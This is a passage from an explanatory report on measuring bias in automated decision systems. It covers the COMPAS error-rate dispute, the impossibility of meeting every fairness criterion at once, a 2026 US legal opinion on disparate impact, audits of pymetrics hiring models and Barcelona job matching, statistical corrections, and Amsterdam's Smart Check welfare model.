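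Finally, the lender reruns the 500 refusals with the correct incomes. If the software now approves 340, a reviewer checks those files and the lender contacts the applicants. Some of them may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. HMRC repeated a simpler version of the payroll check on its open cases and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025. It backdated payments to eligible claimants, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

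None of this is possible unless the deployer has kept certain records for every decision:

- the inputs exactly as the software received them, with their source and date
- the versions of the model, threshold and matching rules in use
- the score, the recommendation and the final decision, with the reason for any override
- every letter sent to the person, and any complaint, appeal or later outcome
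- a log of changes to the process, with the name of whoever approved each one

HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how many claimants had received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions instead of the usual six-page one, or how long it took on average to restore a payment. It discovered only after the rollout had begun that the matching covered five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. Nobody had noticed earlier because the share of claims that matched had stayed about the same.

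## Which differences should count as bias

An organisation with complete records can measure the gap between two groups in several ways, and the measures often disagree. People who call a system fair usually have one of four standards in mind:

- equal selection rates: each group gets the favourable decision equally often
- equal error rates: people who deserve the same decision run the same risk of a wrong one, whatever their group
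- equal meaning of a score: among people with the same score, the same share turn out well in each group, which statisticians call calibration
- equal treatment of like cases: two people who differ only in their group get the same decision

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another without any fault in its code. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a job would do it well. A system that made no errors would recommend exactly those people. A recommendation would mean the same for both sexes, but the women's impact ratio would be 0.6.

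### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known in 2016 through an argument about COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Courts in several US states consulted such scores when setting bail or sentencing. In May of that year the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters obtained the scores and checked who faced new charges within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

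| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Charged again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the error rates. Among defendants who faced no new charges, the software rated 45% of Black defendants as risky, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did face new charges, it rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants. Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants, and ProPublica called the software biased.

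Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied in July that these were the wrong rates. When judges read a score, they don't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so they need to know how often people with that score do. By this standard the label meant nearly the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated as risky faced new charges.

Both sides had calculated correctly from data on the same people, but they used different measures. The false positive rate is the share of people who stayed out of trouble but had been rated risky, so it is the natural measure for a defendant who fears being jailed needlessly. Precision, the natural measure for the judge, is the share of people rated risky who later got into trouble.

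The fourth standard was also inconclusive. COMPAS did not use race as an input, so changing a defendant's race on the form would not have changed the score. ProPublica also compared defendants with similar age, sex, criminal history and later offending, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. But the score also drew on other information, such as education and drug problems, so whether two defendants count as "alike" depends on whether they must match on that information as well.

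Women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal history, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. For a score to mean the same for both sexes, the software has to rate a woman lower than a man with an identical record, which would count as bias in a matched-pair test. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a COMPAS score that took account of sex, because including sex made the score more accurate.

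### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed later in 2016 that Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by improving its software a little. The proof takes three steps. In a group of N people with base rate b, the software correctly flags (1 − FNR) × b × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − b) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

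FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000, each with a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
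| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 350 of 500 = 70% | 210 of 300 = 70% |
| False negative rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 300 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 13% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Making a different pair of measures equal across the groups shifts the gap to another measure. If precision is 70% and the false positive rate is 13% in both groups, the software can catch only 150 of group A's 500 reoffenders, which raises its false negative rate for that group to 70%.

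The same formula shows how much of ProPublica's finding came from the base rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The gap in error rates therefore doesn't show that the software was worse at judging Black defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend were still more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated high risk, and equal precision doesn't prevent that.

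The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the software never flags anyone wrongly, which makes both false positive rates zero. Better prediction reduces the conflict. With 95% precision and a 5% false negative rate, the false positive rates in the example would be 5% and 2%. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores rather than flags. If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average can't be the same across groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Equal selection rates are harder to reconcile with the other criteria, since even perfect prediction gives unequal selection rates when base rates differ.

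An organisation can still equalise one of the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group. But in the US, Title VII has since 1991 forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### When the base rates are themselves in doubt

Critics of Northpointe's reply point out that the Broward records show only who was charged, and many crimes never lead to a charge. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black offenders are more likely to be caught, and the measured base rates will differ more between racial groups than behaviour does.

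The effect can be large. Suppose 600 people in each of the two invented groups reoffend, but police catch 500 of them in group A and 300 in group B. The measured base rates are 50% and 30%, as in the table, and precision is still 70% for both. The score therefore appears to mean the same thing in both groups, but this apparent equality comes from unequal policing. Although the groups behave identically, the software flags 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. It leaves at most 250 real reoffenders unflagged in group A and at least 300 in group B.

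This objection weakens the argument that a score is fair because it is calibrated, although Chouldechova's formula still holds for any label. The objection is stronger when the label depends heavily on judgement, as a supervisor's rating does, than when it records something like a missed loan payment. If supervisors underrate women, a hiring model trained on their ratings will underrate women too while appearing accurate. An employer can check the ratings against something less subjective, such as orders shipped or accidents, but nobody can make the same check on crimes that the police never recorded.

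An accurate base rate can also reflect an earlier injustice. Fewer women may hold a forklift certificate because fewer employers offered them the training. People disagree about whether the next employer should have to do anything about the resulting gap.

### The Justice Department's case against disparate impact

US employment law contains two of the four standards. Title VII bans unequal treatment, and it also bans disparate impact that the employer can't justify. On 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that would narrow the second ban until it mainly helped enforce the first.

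The Office interprets the law's ban on discrimination "because of" race or sex as a rule about motives. It also argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another.

Its main argument is that if a gap alone can bring a lawsuit, employers will be under pressure to choose people by race. Nearly every job requirement excludes some group more than another, and selecting by race is the easiest way for an employer to close the gap and protect itself. The Office's example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim, so firefighters who had earned promotion lost it. The Office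 reasons that because the government may not itself discriminate by race, it may not push employers into doing so.

The Office does not propose to abolish the doctrine. It would keep it as a means of exposing hidden intent, a reading it supports with *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision in which the Supreme Court required circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The three steps of a disparate-impact case would remain, but each would become harder for the person suing:

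- They would have to show, from the first complaint onwards, that one particular practice caused the gap.
- The employer could then defend the practice as reasonable or helpful for a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.
- Any alternative would have to serve the employer just as well, including on cost. If that was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

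Applicants rejected by hiring software could find it especially hard to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, since they rarely know which feature lowered their score. Title VII helps somewhat by letting a court treat a whole selection process as one practice when its parts can't be separated for analysis.

The Office also attacks what the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, require of an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of validity study. A criterion-related study shows that a test predicts job performance or is significantly correlated with it. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job needs, such as patience. The Office counts 34, 19 and 25 "essential" documentation requirements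 for the three kinds, respectively, and argues that employers who can't afford such a study will balance their hiring by race instead.

### The replies

A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, responded on 1 July. According to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never banned only intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Office relies on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and overlooks how the majority reconciled the two bans. In their view, *Callais*, a case about drawing electoral districts by race, has little to do with hiring. They also say that the Office cites no evidence that the doctrine drives employers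 to choose by race.

The former officials are particularly worried about automated systems. They think disparate impact is one of the few legal reasons employers have to check whether their software creates unjustified barriers, and that the opinion would let employers buy screening tools nobody has validated for the job.

The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes the premise that a gap alone creates liability in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026). It says an employer is liable only if it can't justify the practice or turns down a workable alternative. It adds that removing a pointless requirement helps everyone it excluded. For example, if a firm stops rejecting applicants over old student-loan debt that has no bearing on the job, white men with such debt also benefit.

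The text of the law favors the critics. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII and required the employer to "demonstrate" that a challenged practice is related to the job in question. A presumption that most common tests are job-related reverses that burden. *Griggs*, the 1971 case that began the doctrine, also poses a problem for the Office, because the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that the risk of hidden intent was serious, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

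The argument about pressure is stronger. New Haven did what the Office describes, and a vendor that adjusts a hiring model until its impact ratio passes 0.8 is responding to a similar incentive. But New Haven lost in the Supreme Court, which held that an employer can't discard a test for racial reasons without strong evidence that keeping it would have been illegal. Employers therefore already faced legal pressure in the other direction. Neither side has measured how often employers give in to either pressure.

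### What the opinion changes

The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII. The Office accepts that statistics can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. Its opinion does not address claims about age, which fall under another law.

The Justice Department (2026) told employers in a press release that they could use aptitude tests and criminal-record checks without fear that a difference in groups' results alone would violate Title VII. The National Women's Law Center warned that employers who rely on this advice do so at their own risk.

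States can set their own rules. New York has amended its Human Rights Law to state that a neutral practice may be illegal because of its effects, even without proof of motive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Employers may argue that the Office's constitutional objections also apply to state law, and a 2025 executive order directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides such statutes. No court has yet settled either question.

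Federal enforcement has changed. Crowell & Moring reported that the EEOC planned to close almost all its pending charges based solely on disparate impact by September 2025, and the firm expects the agency to send new complainants straight to court. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists said that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits of group disparities in recent years, but they advised employers to keep collecting the data in case of a lawsuit.

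The Uniform Guidelines still appear to be in force. The EEOC had expected to finalise its planned rescission in November 2026, but there was no sign of a published rule by early December. According to the National Law Review, the rescission would cover only the EEOC's own interpretation, leaving other agencies free to apply the Guidelines, and a separate proposal would end the duty to keep records by race and sex. Employers would also lose some certainty, because courts have long accepted a validity study that meets the Guidelines' standards as a defence, and no one knows whether they will continue to.

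### What evidence can settle

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether a requirement predicts performance, which a criterion-related study can test. Suppose the warehouse firm looks up 400 supervisors it hired before it began to reward the forklift certificate. Records from before the rule are especially useful because the study needs people both with and without the certificate. Of the 200 who had one, 150 (75%) did well, and of the 200 without one, 140 (70%) did well. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the certificate may help or may be useless.

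When the evidence is weak, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the Guidelines, this study would not justify the requirement, and the firm would have to show instead that supervisors drive forklifts. Under the Office's reading, the firm would need no study, because a forklift certificate plausibly helps in a warehouse.

Another factual question is whether a method with less unequal results would work as well. Suppose the vendor builds a second version of its model that ignores the certificate, and tests both versions on 500 men and 500 women whose later performance is known.

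| | With the certificate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 180 | 160 |
| Women recommended | 120 | 140 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Recommended applicants who did well | 225 of 300 | 222 of 300 |

The second version looks nearly as good, but proving it would take a lot of data. If the two were equally effective, the firm would need about 5,800 hires under each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the second was no more than 2 points worse. Testing both versions on the same people, as here, takes fewer people because the versions agree about most applicants. Few rejected applicants could assemble even that much data, so a rule that lets the employer win whenever effectiveness is debatable would defeat most of them.

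The vendor is better placed to find a less discriminatory model, because it can train and compare many versions before anyone sues. In lending, according to Watkins and colleagues, regulators may ask a bank to prove that it has chosen the least discriminatory model that still meets its business needs. A bank that finds a better one has to adopt it and repeat the assessment.

In hiring, the Office's opinion makes this kind of search legally risky. The Office accepts that refusing an equally good, less unequal alternative can suggest hidden intent to discriminate. But it also holds that a neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the gap in the vendor's example were by race instead of sex, an employer that picked the second version because it narrowed the gap could face a claim from the applicants who lost places, and one that kept the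 first could face a claim from those it excluded. An employer is safer if it can show that the dropped feature did not predict performance, since it then has a reason for the change unrelated to race.

No measurement can show how much a smaller gap is worth. If the figures in the table were exact, dropping the certificate would put 20 women forward in place of 20 men and leave the firm with three fewer good supervisors in every 300. Someone who thinks only predicted performance should count would keep the certificate, while someone who thinks employers should accept a small loss where women have had less access to training would drop it. With COMPAS, the choice is how many harmless people a court may detain to prevent one more crime, and whether that number may differ by race.

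## Whether a good overall ratio can hide discrimination

People who agree on a standard of fairness can still reach opposite conclusions if they combine different sets of decisions. Suppose an employer fills two jobs, and each attracts 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 for group A |
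| Office job | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.58 for group B |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.95 for group B |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance (z is 2.9 for the warehouse job and 3.5 for the office job). The pooled figures pass easily, with a z of 0.5, because the two gaps run in opposite directions and almost cancel out, but applicants from group B are still at a disadvantage for the office job.

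Pooling jobs can also create a gap in selection rates that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job selects 60% of applicants from either group and another selects 20%. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the first job but only 20 of 100 in group B do, and the rest apply for the second, the overall selection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, showed a similar pattern in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of men and 35% of women, but individual departments showed little sign of bias against women. The overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

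### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden gaps of this kind in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. They analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block publication.

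Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in pymetrics's own database. The model recommended any applicant who scored above 0.5, and in the average position 58% of applicants did. The researchers had no data on final hiring decisions, but they believe that employers usually rejected the other applicants without looking at them.

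Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate was 0.90 times the White rate, and every group's ratio was above 0.8. The researchers then examined each position with at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

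| Group | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

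The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.

If the models had recommended every group in the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward. The average gap was 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. The true gaps are probably a little smaller, because chance has usually raised the highest selection rate in a position.

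The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 490 applications each from Black candidates, roughly three times as many as the other positions analysed. One likely reason is that a gap is easier to confirm with more applicants, so some positions with fewer applicants may have equally large gaps that the test could not confirm.

Averaging the ratios by occupation would still have hidden most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, Black applicants' average ratio was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group where an average fell below 0.8, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

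### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing 772 positions at the 5% level would produce about 39 significant gaps even if every model treated the groups alike. With a Bonferroni correction, each position would need a p-value below 0.00006, and many real gaps would fail that test. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large.)

The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tolerates a few false alarms. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit that rises with its rank:

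limit = 0.05 × k / m

The analyst finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then flags that position and every position ranked above it. Suppose an auditor tests ten positions, and four of them have p-values over 0.2. The other six are:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |

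The auditor flags four positions, including the one at rank 3, even though it does not meet its own limit. The auditor would flag six without any correction and only two with the Bonferroni correction.

On average, at most about 5% of the positions this method flags are false alarms, or roughly 4 of the 82. The correction made the most difference for Hispanic applicants, where chance could explain most of the 46 positions that were significant at first.

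Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to a regulator, which may be choosing suspicious employers to investigate. An investigator can look into a false alarm and drop it. Someone who wants to publish the number of positions with adverse impact needs the correction because there is no follow-up to remove false alarms.

### The audit that pymetrics passed

Pymetrics had already paid for an outside audit in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the company passed. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University through a grant before the auditors delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though the auditors state that the employees did not write or alter the results.

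The auditors examined pymetrics' code and its completed work on seven models. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players of its games who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. The lowest group's pass rate had to be at least 80% of the highest group's at two cut-offs. If a model failed, staff looked for another combination of game features, and if none passed, they released nothing. The auditors fed the system manipulated training data and could not get a biased model past the test. The software did not stop employees from skipping the test, but a second data scientist had to review a checklist of more than 100 questions before release.

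The two studies are compatible because they tested the models on different people. Black players in the reference group may play differently from the Black candidates who apply for a particular job, so a model can pass when tested on one group and fail on the other. The auditors warned that the reference group might not resemble future applicants. They had agreed not to examine combinations of race and sex, or the annual checks that pymetrics said it ran on live models.

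Seven models is also a small sample. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact against Black applicants, a random sample of seven positions will include none of them 46% of the time.

According to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026), earlier audits missed the gaps because they looked at results in aggregate. The company's own researchers did this in their analysis, but Wilson and colleagues examined models one at a time. They found no failures because they relied on the reference group and looked at few models.

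### Applicants of unknown race

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, which probably explains much of the missing data, since the company told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players filled in its optional survey.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data led them to undercount, because the totals omit some people in the affected positions and every position with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. However, the ratio for a single position could be too high or too low. Suppose a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, a ratio of 0.75. Another 150 Black applicants did not give their race. If the model recommended 60% of them, the true ratio is 0.90, and if it recommended 30%, the true ratio is 0.60.

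An auditor can check whether applicants who report their demographics are typical. For four clients that shared their own records, pymetrics compared what applicants had told the employer with what they had told pymetrics. Applicants were more willing to tell pymetrics, and this was equally true across demographic groups. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't account for people who told neither. Researchers sometimes guess race from names, but Bommasani and colleagues did not have the names. The federal workforce reports that the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish would not have helped either, because they count a company's employees but not the applicants it rejected.

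### When the same people fail everywhere

Even an impact ratio of 1.00 at every employer can hide harm to individuals. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of men and 40% of women, so every ratio is 1.00. If each employer rejects different people, almost everyone will pass at least one employer's screening. But if they all reject the same people, 40% of applicants will be rejected by all ten.

The pymetrics records link each person's applications to different employers. About 84% of applicants applied only once, but more than 500,000 applied several times. Among those who applied for four positions, about 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figure would have been 3%. A more careful comparison, using the actual rejection rate of every position each person applied for, still showed more people rejected everywhere they applied than independent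 decisions would produce. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 models served more than one employer, so a candidate could fail twice on exactly the same score. But when the company ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, even the least successful got 52 recommendations. The researchers then simulated people applying more widely, but only for positions linked by shared applicants to the ones they had already applied for. These people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

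Bommasani and colleagues suspect that this pattern is distinctive to screening by a single vendor. They found no excess of applicants rejected by every employer in the correspondence study by Kline, Rose and Walters. But that study's invented candidates were meant to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different vendor. The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so they can't tell from this comparison how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor.

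### Equal totals in Barcelona

The Barcelona Activa audit found hidden gaps in a process where staff made many of the choices. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women's share of hires was close to their share of registrants, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The gaps appear when the shortlists are broken down by type of vacancy.

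| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in the low-paid and part-time vacancies but worse in the rest. The gap in the middle salary band is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its ratio of 0.786 is so close to the 0.8 threshold that falling just below it means little. The salary figures also seem to leave out many records, because men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.9%, is higher than their rate in any of the three bands.

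The results for the audit's smallest groups are harder to interpret. Staff shortlisted 3.5% of 285 non-binary candidates, or about ten people. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted 34. Galdón-Clavell treats this as a sign of a problem, not as a measure of its size. For candidates from outside the EU, the paper gives a group size of 242 and the share who reached an employer as 0.077%. Those figures can't describe the same group, since one person in 242 is 0.4%.

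Nobody can tell from the records where the gaps arose. A single analyst handled each vacancy, and the agency didn't record which filters the analyst applied or why the analyst left someone off the shortlist. About 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender, and none included skills or work experience. Women applying for different vacancies can't explain the gaps, because analysts did the matching. But the men may have had more relevant experience, or employers may have set requirements that favoured them.

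Combining years hides changes, just as combining jobs does. If there were about as many women as men, the fall in the shortlisting gap from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points raised the women's ratio from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, moving it above the four-fifths threshold. A single figure for all five years would show neither the early problem nor the improvement.

### The limits of finer slicing

Dividing the data further also creates problems. It produces smaller samples, in which even a large gap may not be statistically significant. More groups also make low ratios more likely by chance, as with New York's 14 combined groups. When Bommasani and colleagues split applicants by race and sex together, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Yet the models recommended Black women at nearly the same rate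 as all Black applicants (53.0% and 52.5%), so part of the increase probably comes from comparing Black women with a higher top rate.

A gap in one position also does not show what caused it. The researchers could not check whether the games predicted performance, or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. A position can also combine different kinds of applicants, since some positions received applications over a long period and the data covers many countries, with London the most common city. If a company's applicants in two countries differ in both racial makeup and game results, combining them could create a racial gap that exists in neither country.

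Auditors can partly solve the problem of small samples by comparing people only within the same job and then adding up the differences. For each job, the auditor works out how many members of group B would succeed if selection ignored group:

expected = group B's applicants × number selected / all applicants

The Mantel–Haenszel test adds up the shortfalls from all the jobs and compares the total with what chance would produce. Suppose each of 20 jobs selects 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B. Each job's z is only 0.5, far from significant. Together the jobs select 80 people from group B when the expected number is 93, and z is 2.3. The test also ignores gaps that arise only because the groups apply for different jobs, as at Berkeley. But it would miss the gaps in the warehouse and office example, because they run in opposite directions and z stays at 0.5.

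Comparisons within a job can also miss disparities. In Barcelona, analysts matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. Auditing each vacancy separately would miss this gap, because it compares only people already matched to the same vacancy. The right level of analysis therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know.

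| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Did this employer's screening for this job exclude a group? | Selection rates in that job, at each stage |
| Does a vendor's product tend to disadvantage a group across its clients? | Differences within each job, added together |
| Which of a vendor's clients have a problem? | Each job separately, with a correction for the number of tests |
| Does the process steer a group towards worse jobs? | The pay and hours of the jobs offered to each group, across all vacancies |
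| Do the same people fail everywhere? | Each person's results across employers |
| Is a gap growing or closing? | The same measure in successive periods |

An analysis of hiring discrimination should usually start with the ratios for each job. The Uniform Guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel has attacked on other grounds, apply the four-fifths rule job by job. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to apply it to vendors in the same way. They point out that New York City's guidance on combined data does not mention the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

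An auditor should choose the breakdowns before seeing the results. Someone who tries salary, age, sector, contract type and every combination of them will almost certainly find a ratio below 0.8 somewhere. If an unplanned breakdown shows a worrying gap, the auditor can report it as a lead and test that one comparison on the next year's applicants.

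## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

A system that passes every test on old records may still fail on new cases. People disagree about how much this should worry an organisation that has tested carefully, and some hold that thorough testing can justify release. Amsterdam made this argument in 2023 for Smart Check, software that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city reported in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public Algorithm Register of Dutch government software, that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at identifying which applications deserved a closer look.

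Others hold that only live use shows how a system behaves. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, told the university's magazine that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred" (Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*). According to Weerts's 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, this is partly because the risk of discrimination depends on how an organisation uses the software, for example on whether people can appeal and get a wrong decision corrected in time.

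### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In June 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of Smart Check. The city had given them several versions of the model. It also ran their tests on its records and sent back the totals, because data protection law prevented it from sharing the records.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article. The city wanted software to do the first check so that investigators could look into fewer people and find problems in a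 larger share of cases. It trained a model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The city then had to decide what a fair result would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model.

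| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data deserved investigation, so the measures were bound to conflict. The city chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged as its measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

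Next, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before replacing a process. Those mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

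The city tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, which makes some records count for more than others. The usual formula is:

weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) / share of records with both

Suppose 400 of 1,000 past investigations concerned non-Western nationals, and 240 of those were justified, compared with 260 of the other 600. Half of all investigations were therefore justified. A justified investigation of a non-Western national gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.24 = 0.83, and an unjustified one gets 1.25. For Western nationals, the weights are 1.15 and 0.88. The model then learns from weighted data in which half of each group's investigations were justified.

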